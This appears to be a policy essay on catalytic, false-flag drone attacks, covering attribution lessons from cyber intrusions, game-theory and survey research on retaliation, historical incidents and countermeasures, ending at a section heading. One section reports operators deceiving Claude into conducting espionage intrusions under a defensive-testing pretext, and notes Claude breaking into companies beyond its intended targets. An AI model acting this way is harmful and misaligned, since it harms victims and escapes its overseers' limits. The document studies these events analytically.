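Fabricated evidence can sometimes be examined and disproved. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. That November, Russia's Channel One showed what it presented as a satellite photograph of a Ukrainian fighter firing at the airliner. Within hours, bloggers and the investigative group Bellingcat had matched parts of the landscape to older pictures online and shown that the aircraft were far too large for the scene. In 2022 a Dutch court found that a Buk missile fired from the ground, in an area held by Russian-backed separatists, had brought down the airliner. The court convicted three men in absentia.

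The Channel One picture was crude and appeared four months after the attack, so it was unlikely to start a war. A forgery would be more dangerous in the first hours, before investigators had reached the site, and it would also be easier to make now. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, examined an AI-generated image that purported to show an Israeli F-35 shot down in the desert. People standing near the jet were as big as the vehicles, and the sand around it showed no sign of an impact. A newer image generator might not make such obvious mistakes.

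Fakes also make genuine evidence easier to dismiss, an effect the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". Germany took a small risk of this kind in its November appeal by using a picture of the suspect that, according to Heute's *Sprengstoff-Drohne* (2026), was made with AI. Such a picture can serve the same purpose as the artists' sketches police have long published, but it needs a clear label in a case where the accused president already says the proof is planted.

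Suppose a video appears the morning after the attack on the frigate and seems to show B's sailors launching the drone. A's analysts should ask for the original file, ask to speak to the person who filmed it, and check the footage against the weather, moonlight and radar records for that night. If nobody can produce the original, A has learned only that somebody wants A to blame B.

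## What cyber attribution teaches and where the comparison fails

Investigators of computer intrusions dealt with planted evidence long before copied drones became a concern. They work mainly from log files and program code, which an intruder can alter, delete or fake. They have still identified many intruders, including some who tried to pass for somebody else, so A's investigators could learn from their methods. But intrusion investigators have usually had far more time than A would have after the attack on its frigate.

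### From code to culprit

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, contrary to the common view that an intrusion is either traceable or not. They divide the process into three layers. On the technical layer, analysts ask how the intruder got in and what the code did. On the operational layer, they work out what kind of operation it was, what preparation it needed and how it was linked to other intrusions. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible and why.

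A 2011 break-in at the security company RSA shows the difference between technical, operational and strategic attribution. Technical analysts could establish from the company's computers that someone had sent a few junior employees an email headed "2011 Recruitment Plan", and that one of them had retrieved it from the junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which contained malicious code. On the operational layer, the theft was part of a larger operation, because intruders reportedly used what they had stolen from RSA to enter the arms company Lockheed Martin. Neither finding identifies a government, so the head of the US National Security Agency was making a strategic judgment when he blamed China in 2012.

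Analysts usually become less certain as they move from technical questions to political ones. Code can show which flaw an intruder used, but it rarely reveals a motive, and more technical detail doesn't necessarily help.

Many of the clues used in cyber attribution are the attackers' habits. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking, and noted that the group turned off its control servers at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan concede that working hours are easy to fake, as are language settings and file names, which investigators also check. Mistakes are harder to fake convincingly. In one case, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the nickname "cpyy" to a man whose online photo album included a folder called "office". The researcher used the buildings in the pictures to find the Shanghai headquarters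 of a Chinese army unit.

The best attributions use evidence from outside the affected computers. In the case known as Moonlight Maze, American officials discovered in 1998 that intruders had been taking files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, informants and old overhead pictures of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few private companies could have done this, which is one reason Rid and Buchanan think governments with strong intelligence agencies have an advantage in attribution.

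They also want investigators to state conclusions as estimates. The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent proposed in the 1960s that "probable" should mean about 75 per cent, give or take 12. A president told on this scale that Russia "probably" did it, rather than simply that Russia did it, would know there is roughly a one in four chance of punishing the wrong country. The quality of the estimate depends on the investigators' resources, the time they have and the intruder's skill.

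Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and have attributed much of the significant activity. The record probably overstates investigators' success, because it leaves out intrusions that no one noticed, and a successful frame-up would appear in it as a correct attribution.

### Three sets of misleading clues

In February 1998 intruders broke into American military computers through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq over weapons inspections, and the connections came from Abu Dhabi. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, at first suspected Iraq. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

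The intruders were three teenagers, two in northern California and one in Israel, who had routed their connections through the Gulf. Investigators found the Californians by tracing the connections back through the internet companies along the route, and the FBI searched their homes on 25 February. The Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, gave an online interview, and Israeli police arrested him in March. Nobody had tried to frame Iraq, but an ordinary hacker's detour looked like an Iraqi operation because it came during a crisis with Iraq.

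In the next case, the attackers planted the clues. On 9 February 2018, a destructive program later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the website, ticketing and wireless network of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. American officials said the intruders had used North Korean internet addresses. Parts of the code also resembled tools used by North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups, and security companies disagreed about who was responsible.

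The strongest clue was a "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools insert in a file to record which tools built it. It matched the header in a file from a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the header listed tools from the late 1990s, while the program referred to a Microsoft component that came out later. This mismatch showed that somebody had copied the header from the North Korean file.

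Exposing the forgery removed one piece of evidence against North Korea but didn't identify the forger. The intruders had emailed infected documents before the Games, and analysts looked for the forger by tracing those documents to servers linked with earlier Russian operations. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks. Russia denies involvement, and no court has tested the evidence.

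Turla, a group that Western governments link to Russia's FSB security service, went further by using real Iranian equipment. British and American agencies reported in October 2019 that it had broken into Iranian hackers' servers and used their tools and infrastructure against targets, mostly in the Middle East. An investigator who correctly traced such an attack to an Iranian server would have been wrong to conclude that the attacker was Iranian.

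Turla's own tools and behavior exposed it. The security company Symantec had found that a victim's computer downloaded a password-stealing program from an Iranian group's server, but the program was a heavily modified version that only Turla was known to use. The agencies also saw Turla scanning networks for an Iranian backdoor, and the Iranians who had installed it would not have needed to search for it. Baliga and colleagues describe the operation as an effort to hide its Russian origin, but Turla may have been at least as interested in the easy access, since it also took the Iranians' own data.

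The Turla case is the most worrying for A. The Olympic forgers had to make a false detail match the rest of the file, and they failed. C would face the same problem if it built a copy of B's drone, but not if it hijacked a real one. After a hijacking, A would have to look for traces of C's own behaviour.

### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

Baliga and colleagues built a game-theory model of such mistakes. A victim may blame the wrong attacker, as in Solar Sunrise. It may also miss an attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. Or it may perceive an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but it turned out to be a test by hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch.

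In the model, one of several possible attackers gets a chance to strike. The victim sees some evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whether to retaliate. It gains from hitting the guilty party and loses from hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough who attacked. Its confidence depends on the evidence and on how often it expects each suspect to attack.

This gives the less suspicious attackers cover. Suppose B and C get equally many chances to attack A, A's evidence points to the right one 80 per cent of the time, and A retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. If B and C each attack at half their chances, evidence pointing to C makes A 80 per cent sure, and A retaliates. Then B becomes more aggressive and attacks at every chance. More of the attacks that look like C's are now B's, so the same evidence leaves A only 67 per cent sure:

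0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.67.

C no longer has to fear retaliation. It can increase its attacks from half of its opportunities to three-quarters before A's confidence climbs back to 75 per cent. B and C need not cooperate or even like each other. Baliga and colleagues criticise the 2018 American cyber strategy for concentrating on China and Russia, because neglecting lesser attackers makes every attacker harder to deter.

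A stranger result is that better evidence can lead to more attacks. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, American monitors raise an alarm for three-quarters of North Korean attacks, but also on a quarter of the occasions when North Korea doesn't attack. The United States will retaliate if it is at least half sure that North Korea attacked. The two sides settle into a pattern in which North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities, so an alarm is as likely to be real as false.

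American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of all attacks. The United States is now certain to retaliate for those attacks. But an alarm without the snippet has become weaker evidence, with only a 40 per cent chance of being real, so the United States would stop retaliating for it. North Korea therefore attacks more often, at a third of its opportunities. The certain punishment doesn't deter it, because only one attack in four is punished and the loss from retaliation is only three times the gain from an attack.

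A could have the same problem if its examiners learned to recognise a hidden mark that B puts on only some of its drones. B could then send unmarked drones, and the examiners would be less likely to attribute the wreckage to B.

Better detection also backfires if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In another example, Iran starts to detect Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but many of them look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust evidence against either country, so it stops retaliating, and both attack whenever they can. In the model, missing an attack is better than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party. Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the victim can identify the attacker as well as before.

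The model also predicts that an impostor will imitate an actor that is aggressive and easy to recognise, because the victim will readily believe that actor was responsible. A state that has fired thousands of distinctive drones at its neighbours fits that description well.

These attackers want to avoid punishment and don't care whether anyone else suffers it, but the catalyst, C, wants A to punish B. In the model, a victim that is readier to retaliate suffers fewer attacks. But that readiness makes the plot more attractive to a catalyst.

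*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a plain-language version by Baliga and his two co-authors, recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origins are clear and forbearance when they aren't. Forbearance suits A well because it denies C the war it wants, but aggressive retaliation suits A less well, since a skilled catalyst would try to make the evidence look clear.

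### When it pays to say nothing

A victim may know who attacked it and still have reasons to keep quiet. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) analyse this choice as a "blame game". An attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, perhaps because the victim can retaliate or because exposure would damage its standing. Accusing a vulnerable attacker benefits the victim, but accusing an invulnerable one only makes the victim look weak. Staying silent also hurts the victim, mainly by angering the public.

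A victim that knows its attacker is invulnerable should tolerate the attack whenever silence costs less than an empty accusation. If it isn't sure, it has to weigh the odds. Let *v* be the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, *g* the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, *f* the cost of a failed accusation and *s* the cost of silence. Blame is the better choice if

*v* × *g* − (1 − *v*) × *f* > −*s*, or *v* > (*f* − *s*) ÷ (*g* + *f*).

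Suppose that *g* is 4, *f* is 6 and *s* is 1. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 10, or 50 per cent, and a victim that puts the chance at 40 per cent should say nothing. If a public outcry raises *s*, the harm from staying silent, to 4, the threshold drops to 20 per cent, and the same victim should make the accusation even though it has learned nothing new about the attacker.

Robert Axelrod, who co-wrote the paper, told R&D World that people wrongly assume a victim should always blame and retaliate. The paper also finds that better attribution rarely deters attacks on its own, because an attacker that nobody can hurt doesn't mind being identified. The victim must also reduce the attacker's gains or increase its losses. Edwards and colleagues add that a large gap in attribution ability between states is dangerous, because a state that can't tell who is attacking it expects to remain a target and may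 decide that it has little to lose by striking first.

In their analysis of the blame game, Edwards and colleagues observe that a third party or an accident can end a stable peace if the victim wrongly believes its rival is responsible and both sides then have reason to hit back. They do not model how the victim comes to hold this false belief, so they do not explain how a catalyst would succeed. In their formula, *v* is the chance that blame will hurt the accused, not the chance that the accused is guilty, so the victim, A, would have to estimate guilt separately.

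Their main physical example is Israel's destruction of a Syrian nuclear facility in 2007. They argue that Syria probably knew who was responsible but didn't blame Israel because it had no good way to respond. In fact, Syria's state news agency said the same day that Israeli aircraft had entered Syrian airspace and dropped munitions on empty land, but it didn't mention a destroyed reactor. This still supports the model's main point, because Syria made silence less damaging by hiding how much it had lost, whereas A could hardly hide the deaths of eleven sailors.

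### What changes when the weapon is physical

Rid and Buchanan thought military incidents were easier to attribute than intrusions, because many weapons carry markings, soldiers wear uniforms and geography narrows the list of suspects. In their example, Israeli F-15s hit a nuclear site in Syria, and investigators could identify the air force from the aircraft type and flight path without knowing who the pilots were.

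Uncrewed weapons weaken part of that argument, because a drone has no uniformed crew and several countries may fly the same model. Geography still helps attribution a great deal. The Solar Sunrise teenagers could appear to be in Abu Dhabi without leaving California, whereas C has to get a drone, and usually some people, to within flying distance of the frigate. A's own radar may have tracked the drone, and C can't edit that recording the way an intruder might edit a log on a computer it controls. Wreckage can mislead A if C prepared it well, but C can't change it once A's divers have recovered it.

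Investigators of cyber intrusions usually have more cases to compare than investigators of incidents involving autonomous systems. Hackers reuse servers and code to save effort, which let Symantec recognise Turla's program on a computer that Iranian hackers seemed to have compromised. A catalyst might attack only once, with equipment it never uses again.

Investigators can also copy a malicious program perfectly and send it to anyone. Rid and Buchanan credit the unusually thorough analysis of Stuxnet to the many companies and institutes that examined the code and published their findings. Kaspersky's researchers could test the Olympic header for the same reason. Nobody can copy a drone's wreckage that way. A would have to let outsiders into its laboratory or give them irreplaceable pieces, and few outsiders could repeat the tests independently.

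Time is the biggest difference. The FBI needed about three weeks to reach the Californian teenagers. Kaspersky explained the forged header roughly a month after the Olympic ceremony, and the United States brought charges after 32 months. The agencies published their report on Turla more than a year after some of the intrusions. Governments could wait because nobody had died and the damage, though expensive or embarrassing, was mostly reversible.

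Within hours, victims' relatives, newspapers and an angry parliament would be demanding that A name a culprit. In the blame game, this pressure makes silence worse for A, so it becomes rational to accuse someone on weaker evidence. It could also push A to retaliate before investigators have found anything useful. Rid and Buchanan warn that in serious cases political events may move faster than attribution. If A's commanders thought a second drone might be coming, they would have even less time to wait for laboratory results.

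Deaths do make a thorough investigation more likely. Rid and Buchanan note that organisations often don't bother to investigate an intrusion that caused no obvious damage. After the attack on the frigate, A would use every satellite, informant and listening post it had, and its allies would probably help. Those sources might expose C, but only if A's leaders waited for the results.

### When AI agents carry out the intrusion

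In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which its Claude model, acting as an agent, did most of the hacking. The operators had told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company. It looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The campaign had about thirty targets, and Claude broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

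Automation on this scale removes some of the habits that investigators rely on. An agent doesn't take lunch breaks that hint at its operator's time zone, and it can write file names in any language the operator chooses. It can also use tools that thousands of people use, as the agent in this campaign mostly did. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) cites research warning that investigators could lose code similarities, working weeks, holidays and language as clues.

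So far, AI has also left traces. Recorded Future describes malicious software from an Iran-linked group that contained emojis in its debugging messages, where human programmers rarely put them. The analysts who found them concluded that the group had generated part of the code with AI and forgotten to clean it up. But emojis only suggest that someone used AI and don't identify who. Any other group that used a similar model might leave the same trace, and a forger could easily add it.

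Anthropic had better evidence because the operators had run the campaign through accounts on its own service. It could see their instructions and the agent's replies as well as the effects on the victims. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Outside researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence for them to check the attribution, which is the usual problem when an attribution is based on private records.

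The company that runs a model can therefore provide important evidence, but only if the attacker uses its service. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no such records with anyone else. Investigators would then depend more on the kinds of evidence that helped in Moonlight Maze, such as informants and intercepted conversations between the people in charge. Generous and colleagues fear that some AI-enabled attacks may become very hard to trace, unlike a nuclear strike, which satellites and forensic tests would help to trace. The 2025 campaign doesn't show that this has happened, since Anthropic noticed the activity and named a culprit.

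Agents also make the strategic layer harder, even when the earlier findings are right. During the 2026 security tests, Claude broke into real companies, which showed that an agent can attack a target its operators never meant it to touch. A victim that traced an intrusion to a foreign government's agent would still need the agent's instructions to find out whether that government had ordered the attack.

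## Whether states retaliate when blame is uncertain

Even if C's deception convinces A's leaders that B probably hit the frigate, C gains nothing unless A strikes B before anyone corrects the mistake and the fighting grows into a war. Governments rarely have to decide whether to retaliate under exactly these conditions, so researchers have used wargames and surveys in which people choose how to respond to an invented attack.

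### Wargames on lost aircraft

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested whether a state responds less violently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. The study divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander.

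All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one group agreed. Two of the crewed-aircraft teams would also have sent forces into Katunia to recover the crew's bodies. In the third, a cyber officer wanted to move forces into position first and strike only if Katunia's behaviour didn't change, but the others overruled the officer and chose to hit a single missile site.

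Seven games is a small sample, but the split was unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of what they had lost, all three would have landed in the crewed group by chance only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

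Real events fit the pattern. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made a big difference if anyone had been aboard. Lin-Greenberg writes in a later book, quoted by Space Daily, that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder".

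This is less reassuring for A than it seems, because the victim in the game lost only a drone, while in the strait a drone killed eleven sailors. That puts A closer to the three teams that chose strikes. A catalyst that wants a war has good reason to kill people and not just destroy a machine. The teams also knew that Katunia had fired, so the game shows how deaths affect a response when blame is clear, but not what officers do when they are unsure who attacked.

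### Surveys on uncertain blame

The survey experiment in *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) described attacks that varied in type (cyber or physical), amount of damage, how soon the victim discovered them and how sure it was of the culprit. People were less willing to retaliate when the attribution was uncertain or the discovery came late, and this held for both cyber and physical attacks. But support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, so uncertainty lowered it from a high starting level.

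The accused government stayed silent in that scenario, but B would deny everything within hours. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) reports three experiments on denials with members of the American public. Participants read that a country's ships had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Some then read that the country had claimed responsibility, and others that it had denied involvement.

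| Accused country | Participants | Evidence in the story | Effect of a denial on support for escalation (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 954 | Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | Nearly 14 points lower |
| Qatar | 477 | Independent observers said the ships looked Qatari | About 20 points lower |
| Iran | 492 | Eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations | Less than a quarter of the first effect, and short of the usual standard of significance |

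In the first experiment, a denial cut support for an air strike by 22 per cent and support for war by 19 per cent. Doubt about the culprit explained about a third of the overall effect. Some people also felt less insulted, or worried less that their country would look weak if it did nothing. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant effect when Russia denied causing an explosion at a NATO base, so the finding is not settled.

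The third row matters most for A and B. A denial helped much less when the evidence was strong, and a skilled catalyst would try to supply strong evidence, so an innocent B would benefit least from its denial when C had framed it well. The experiments also compare denial with confession, which an innocent B would never make. Denying worked better than confessing, but a majority could still favour a strike after a denial.

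### Accidents, hacks and software errors

B might instead say that its drone had malfunctioned. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, come closest to testing how such a claim would be received. They asked American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

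So "our software made a mistake" may be a worse excuse than "our officer made a mistake". One possible reason is that the experts saw fielding an unreliable weapon as a reckless human decision. If that is right, B would do better to blame a person, and a government that values peace over accuracy might be tempted to do so even when the software was at fault.

In a second experiment in the same article, however, experts were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. A's officials might therefore hesitate to retaliate if their case against B relied mainly on an AI assessment.

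More recent studies mostly address different questions. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) varied how autonomous a drone was in three surveys of the American public, but it measured how much people blamed the drone's operators for civilian deaths, not whether they wanted to punish a foreign country. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* extends research beyond the United States, but it concerns support for using such weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), teams of national security experts played through a crisis with China. The researchers varied the accuracy of the teams' new American AI-enabled weapon and the training of its crew, but not how the teams explained the actions of an enemy's weapon.

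No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to compare responses to the same fatal strike when officials call it an ordered attack, an accident, a hack or an autonomous system's error. The "hack" version would be especially useful to test because people might forgive B for being hacked or blame it for leaving the weapon unprotected.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a game run by Stanford University's Hoover Institution in which congressional staff and China specialists played Chinese military leaders, and an AI-enabled defensive system caused a crisis over Taiwan. Because the scenario was written to produce a crisis, the game can show how people argue during a crisis but not how likely one is.

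### What the participants can show about leaders

Students are easy to recruit in large numbers, but few know what an air-defence battery can do or have ever advised a commander. Members of the public don't make the decision either, but their answers matter because elected leaders expect political consequences if they ignore public opinion. Bloch and McManus cite surveys in which democratic elites say public opinion guides their foreign policy preferences. They also expect elites to be at least as concerned as the public about the country's reputation, but less uncertain about who attacked, because elites see secret intelligence.

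Officers know the weapons and write the options that leaders choose from, but Lin-Greenberg notes that officers may give less weight to public opinion than politicians would. Players know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than they would be in a real crisis. If so, the three teams' decisions to strike somewhat overstate the danger. The difference between drone and crewed losses should be more reliable, because all seven teams faced the same low stakes. Researchers still disagree about how differently elites and ordinary people behave in such experiments.

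Most of these studies also use American participants, and the opponent is usually much weaker than the United States. Bloch and McManus expect a denial to matter less when the opponent is strong, because fewer people would want to fight it even without a denial. No study has directly tested two rivals like A and B, which both have navies in the same strait.

### When doubt holds a government back

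A government that isn't sure who attacked it can usually gain by waiting, because more evidence may arrive and it can still strike later. Cyber-attacks provide the longest record of this. Kaminska (2021), in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, links American tolerance of cyber-attacks to uncertainty. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) reports the optimists' point that no cyber-attack had yet led a state to respond with armed force, but also the worry that states were getting closer to causing deaths. A partial exception to the optimists' claim is Israel's bombing in May 2019 of a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, though the two sides were already exchanging fire that weekend.

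Most cyber-attacks kill nobody, so fatal incidents are a better comparison for A.

| Incident | Deaths | Who the victim blamed | Military response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion aboard the USS *Maine*, Havana, February 1898 | About 260 | Many Americans blamed Spain | War after about ten weeks |
| Missiles hit the USS *Stark*, Persian Gulf, May 1987 | 37 | Iraq, which said it was a mistake | None |
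| Sinking of the *Cheonan*, Yellow Sea, March 2010 | 46 | North Korea, after eight weeks | None |
| Drone strike on Tower 22, Jordan, January 2024 | 3 | Militias backed by Iran | Air strikes in Iraq and Syria after five days |
| Shootings near Pahalgam, Kashmir, April 2025 | 26 | Pakistan, which denied it | Missile strikes after 15 days |

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and only Tower 22 involved an uncrewed weapon. But they show that states often wait days or weeks before responding to an attack, and that even attacks that kill many people do not always lead to war. South Korea cut off most trade with the North after the sinking of its warship *Cheonan*, but did not attack. After Tower 22, the United States struck militias and Iranian forces in Iraq and Syria but did not strike Iranian territory, although President Biden had blamed Iran.

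Admitting a mistake can let both governments back down, as happened after an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* during the Iran–Iraq War. Iraq apologised, said its pilot had taken the ship for an Iranian one and later paid compensation, and Washington accepted this. Similar explanations helped to end the BrahMos and RC-135 incidents in 2022. Because neither side wanted a fight, they helped even though the first official account was wrong in one case and doubtful in the other.

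Governments have also held back after more recent strikes. NATO waited for evidence about the missile at Przewodów, while Britain and Germany responded to the drones at Akrotiri and Leipzig with defensive and diplomatic measures. However, the deaths at Przewodów were accidental, and the drone attacks killed nobody.

### When doubt makes retaliation more likely

More time to investigate does not always correct a mistake. An American naval inquiry spent weeks investigating the loss of the *Maine* and concluded that a mine had sunk the ship, though it did not say who had laid it. A Spanish inquiry blamed an explosion inside the hull. Much later, in 1976, a study for the US Navy found that an internal coal fire was the most likely cause. The United States had other reasons to fight Spain over Cuba, but the American inquiry's finding helped the people who wanted a war, and nobody could disprove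 it before the war began.

Anger may help explain why the target of an unclaimed attack is often sure who did it when outsiders with the same information are not. *Can you have it both ways?* argues that targets are more likely to be angry, and that anger makes people feel certain, look for someone to blame and examine the evidence less carefully. An experiment about a terrorist attack gave this explanation some support. A's parliament could therefore be convinced of B's guilt while A's allies were still asking for proof. A would see their doubt as disloyalty, but the allies might be judging the evidence more accurately.

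States also need less evidence to retaliate against a country they already consider hostile. The United States forgave Iraq, which it was quietly helping, for the 37 deaths on the *Stark*. Five months later, it took only three days to retaliate against Iran over the *Sea Isle City*, a much less deadly attack that it blamed on Iran on evidence the ICJ later found insufficient. The frigate's attacker would look more like Iran than Iraq to A.

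Uncertainty can also be politically convenient, both for politicians who want to retaliate and for those who don't. *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* reports that in 2016, after the hacking linked to the American election, senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham called for aggressive measures against Russia, while Donald Trump, then president-elect, said Russia's role was unclear. All three had much the same public evidence. If A's leaders already want to fight B, doubt may not restrain them.

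India retaliated for the Pahalgam shootings while blame was still in dispute. A little-known militant group claimed the attack, then withdrew the claim and said hackers had posted it. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to join a neutral investigation. India struck on 7 May 2025, and the two nuclear powers fought with missiles, aircraft and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May. India may well have been right about who was behind the shootings, but its decision did not depend on proof that would have satisfied outsiders. A catalyst could hope for the same reaction, though four days of fighting is probably well short of what it would want.

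Whether A's strike leads to war depends partly on how B interprets it. Johnson (2021) points out in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that a threatened state's aggressive response may look unprovoked to the other side. An innocent B has even more reason to misread A than a guilty B, because it knows it did nothing to provoke the attack.

A government's own systems can also mislead it. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses a September CNN report about false AI-generated intelligence on a Chinese ship during the American war with Iran. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) takes the most alarming view of the episode. No war with China followed, and the error occurred without a catalyst, but C could try to plant false data where such a system would pick it up.

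AI does not always push towards escalation, though. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a Taiwan Strait game from December 2023 in which the human team was at times aggressive, while generative AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive. This was a single game, and it used older models.

### How repeated incidents use up patience

A may believe B's first claim of a malfunction and reject the third. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is sending drones across the boundary on purpose. If it is, A expects an incursion in half of all months. If B's drones are merely unreliable, A expects one in a fifth of months. The figures are invented, but each month with an incursion then makes deliberate action two and a half times as likely relative to accident:

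| Months in a row with an incursion | A's belief that B is acting deliberately |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 63% |

The calculation treats each month's accidents as independent, which may be badly wrong. A faulty batch of receivers or a permanent jammer could cause an incursion every month without anyone intending one, and Russian jamming may have sent Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states in this way. A would then learn little from the repetition. A catalyst could exploit a mistaken assumption of independence by causing several harmless strays before staging a serious attack.

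Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could weaken restraint, especially in a country with few drones. One of the drone teams threatened to use force if Katunia shot down another aircraft. Such a warning may deter a rival, but a catalyst also learns from it that shooting down another aircraft could provoke the use of force. Restraint can also encourage more incidents. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a drone when they did not expect retaliation.

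### The historical record

No modern war is known to have begun because of a third party's false-flag attack with an uncrewed system, and no attempt at such an attack has been confirmed. Iran's claims about LUCAS drones and the Ukrainian theory about the crash in Rize remain allegations without physical evidence.

The nearest modern case of catalytic war may be the Six-Day War of 1967, which involved a false report instead of a staged attack. In May the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. This was untrue. Egypt moved its army into Sinai. Its chief of staff visited Syria and found no sign of the Israeli build-up, but Egypt went on to close the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Israel attacked on 5 June. Most historians doubt that Moscow wanted a war, so the case probably doesn't meet the strict definition. But it shows that false information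 from a third party can help start a chain of decisions that ends in war, even when the deceived state has had time to check it.

Horowitz and colleagues write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. The stray German raid on London in August 1940 is an exception, so the claim is too strong as a general rule, but it fits countries still at peace better.

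The clean record is hard to trust, partly because a successful deception would not appear in it. Historians would write that B attacked A and always denied it. Operation Northwoods stayed secret for about 35 years, even though the American government never carried it out. Any similar plan involving modern drones would still be secret.

Secret successes explain the absence of older cases better than the absence of recent ones involving drones. A secret success with drones would require a war that began with a drone strike that the accused party denied, and none of the best-known wars between states since 2020 began that way. Russia openly invaded Ukraine in 2022. Israel openly attacked Iran in 2025, as did the United States and Israel in 2026. India and Pakistan fought after an attack whose sponsor was disputed, but gunmen carried it out.

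The lack of opportunity probably matters more. Few governments or armed groups had a long-range attack drone before the late 2010s, and fewer could have copied or captured a rival's. There may have been no attempts so far, in which case the record contains no information about how often they would succeed.

Even several secret failures would prove little. If each of ten attempts had a 26 per cent chance of starting a war, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all ten failed. At the rate in the earlier hypothetical example, one war in about 220 attempts, a war would become more likely than not only after more than 150 attempts.

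## Measures that make provocation harder and mistakes easier to correct

Nobody has confirmed an attempt to start a war this way, so no measure against it has a track record. The best available way to judge a measure is by which step of C's plot it would interrupt. C has to stage the incident, mislead A's investigators, get A to act too soon, and then hope that a limited response grows into a war.

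| Measure | Step it interrupts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated navigation and command signals | Staging the incident | C flies a copy instead |
| Records of exported, lost and captured drones | Misleading the investigators | B leaves some drones off the list |
| Joint investigation | Misleading the investigators | It takes months |
| Rules of behaviour for drones near other forces | Acting too soon | C fakes a violation |
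| Hotlines and prompt notification | Acting too soon | B lies, or nobody answers |
| Stated limits on retaliation | Escalating after a limited response | B doesn't believe them |

Several modest measures can together reduce the risk of war substantially. In the earlier invented example, one attempt had about a one in 220 chance of causing a war. If four measures each made a different step a quarter less likely to succeed, the chance would fall by about 68 per cent, to roughly one in 700.

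### Authenticated commands and missing drones

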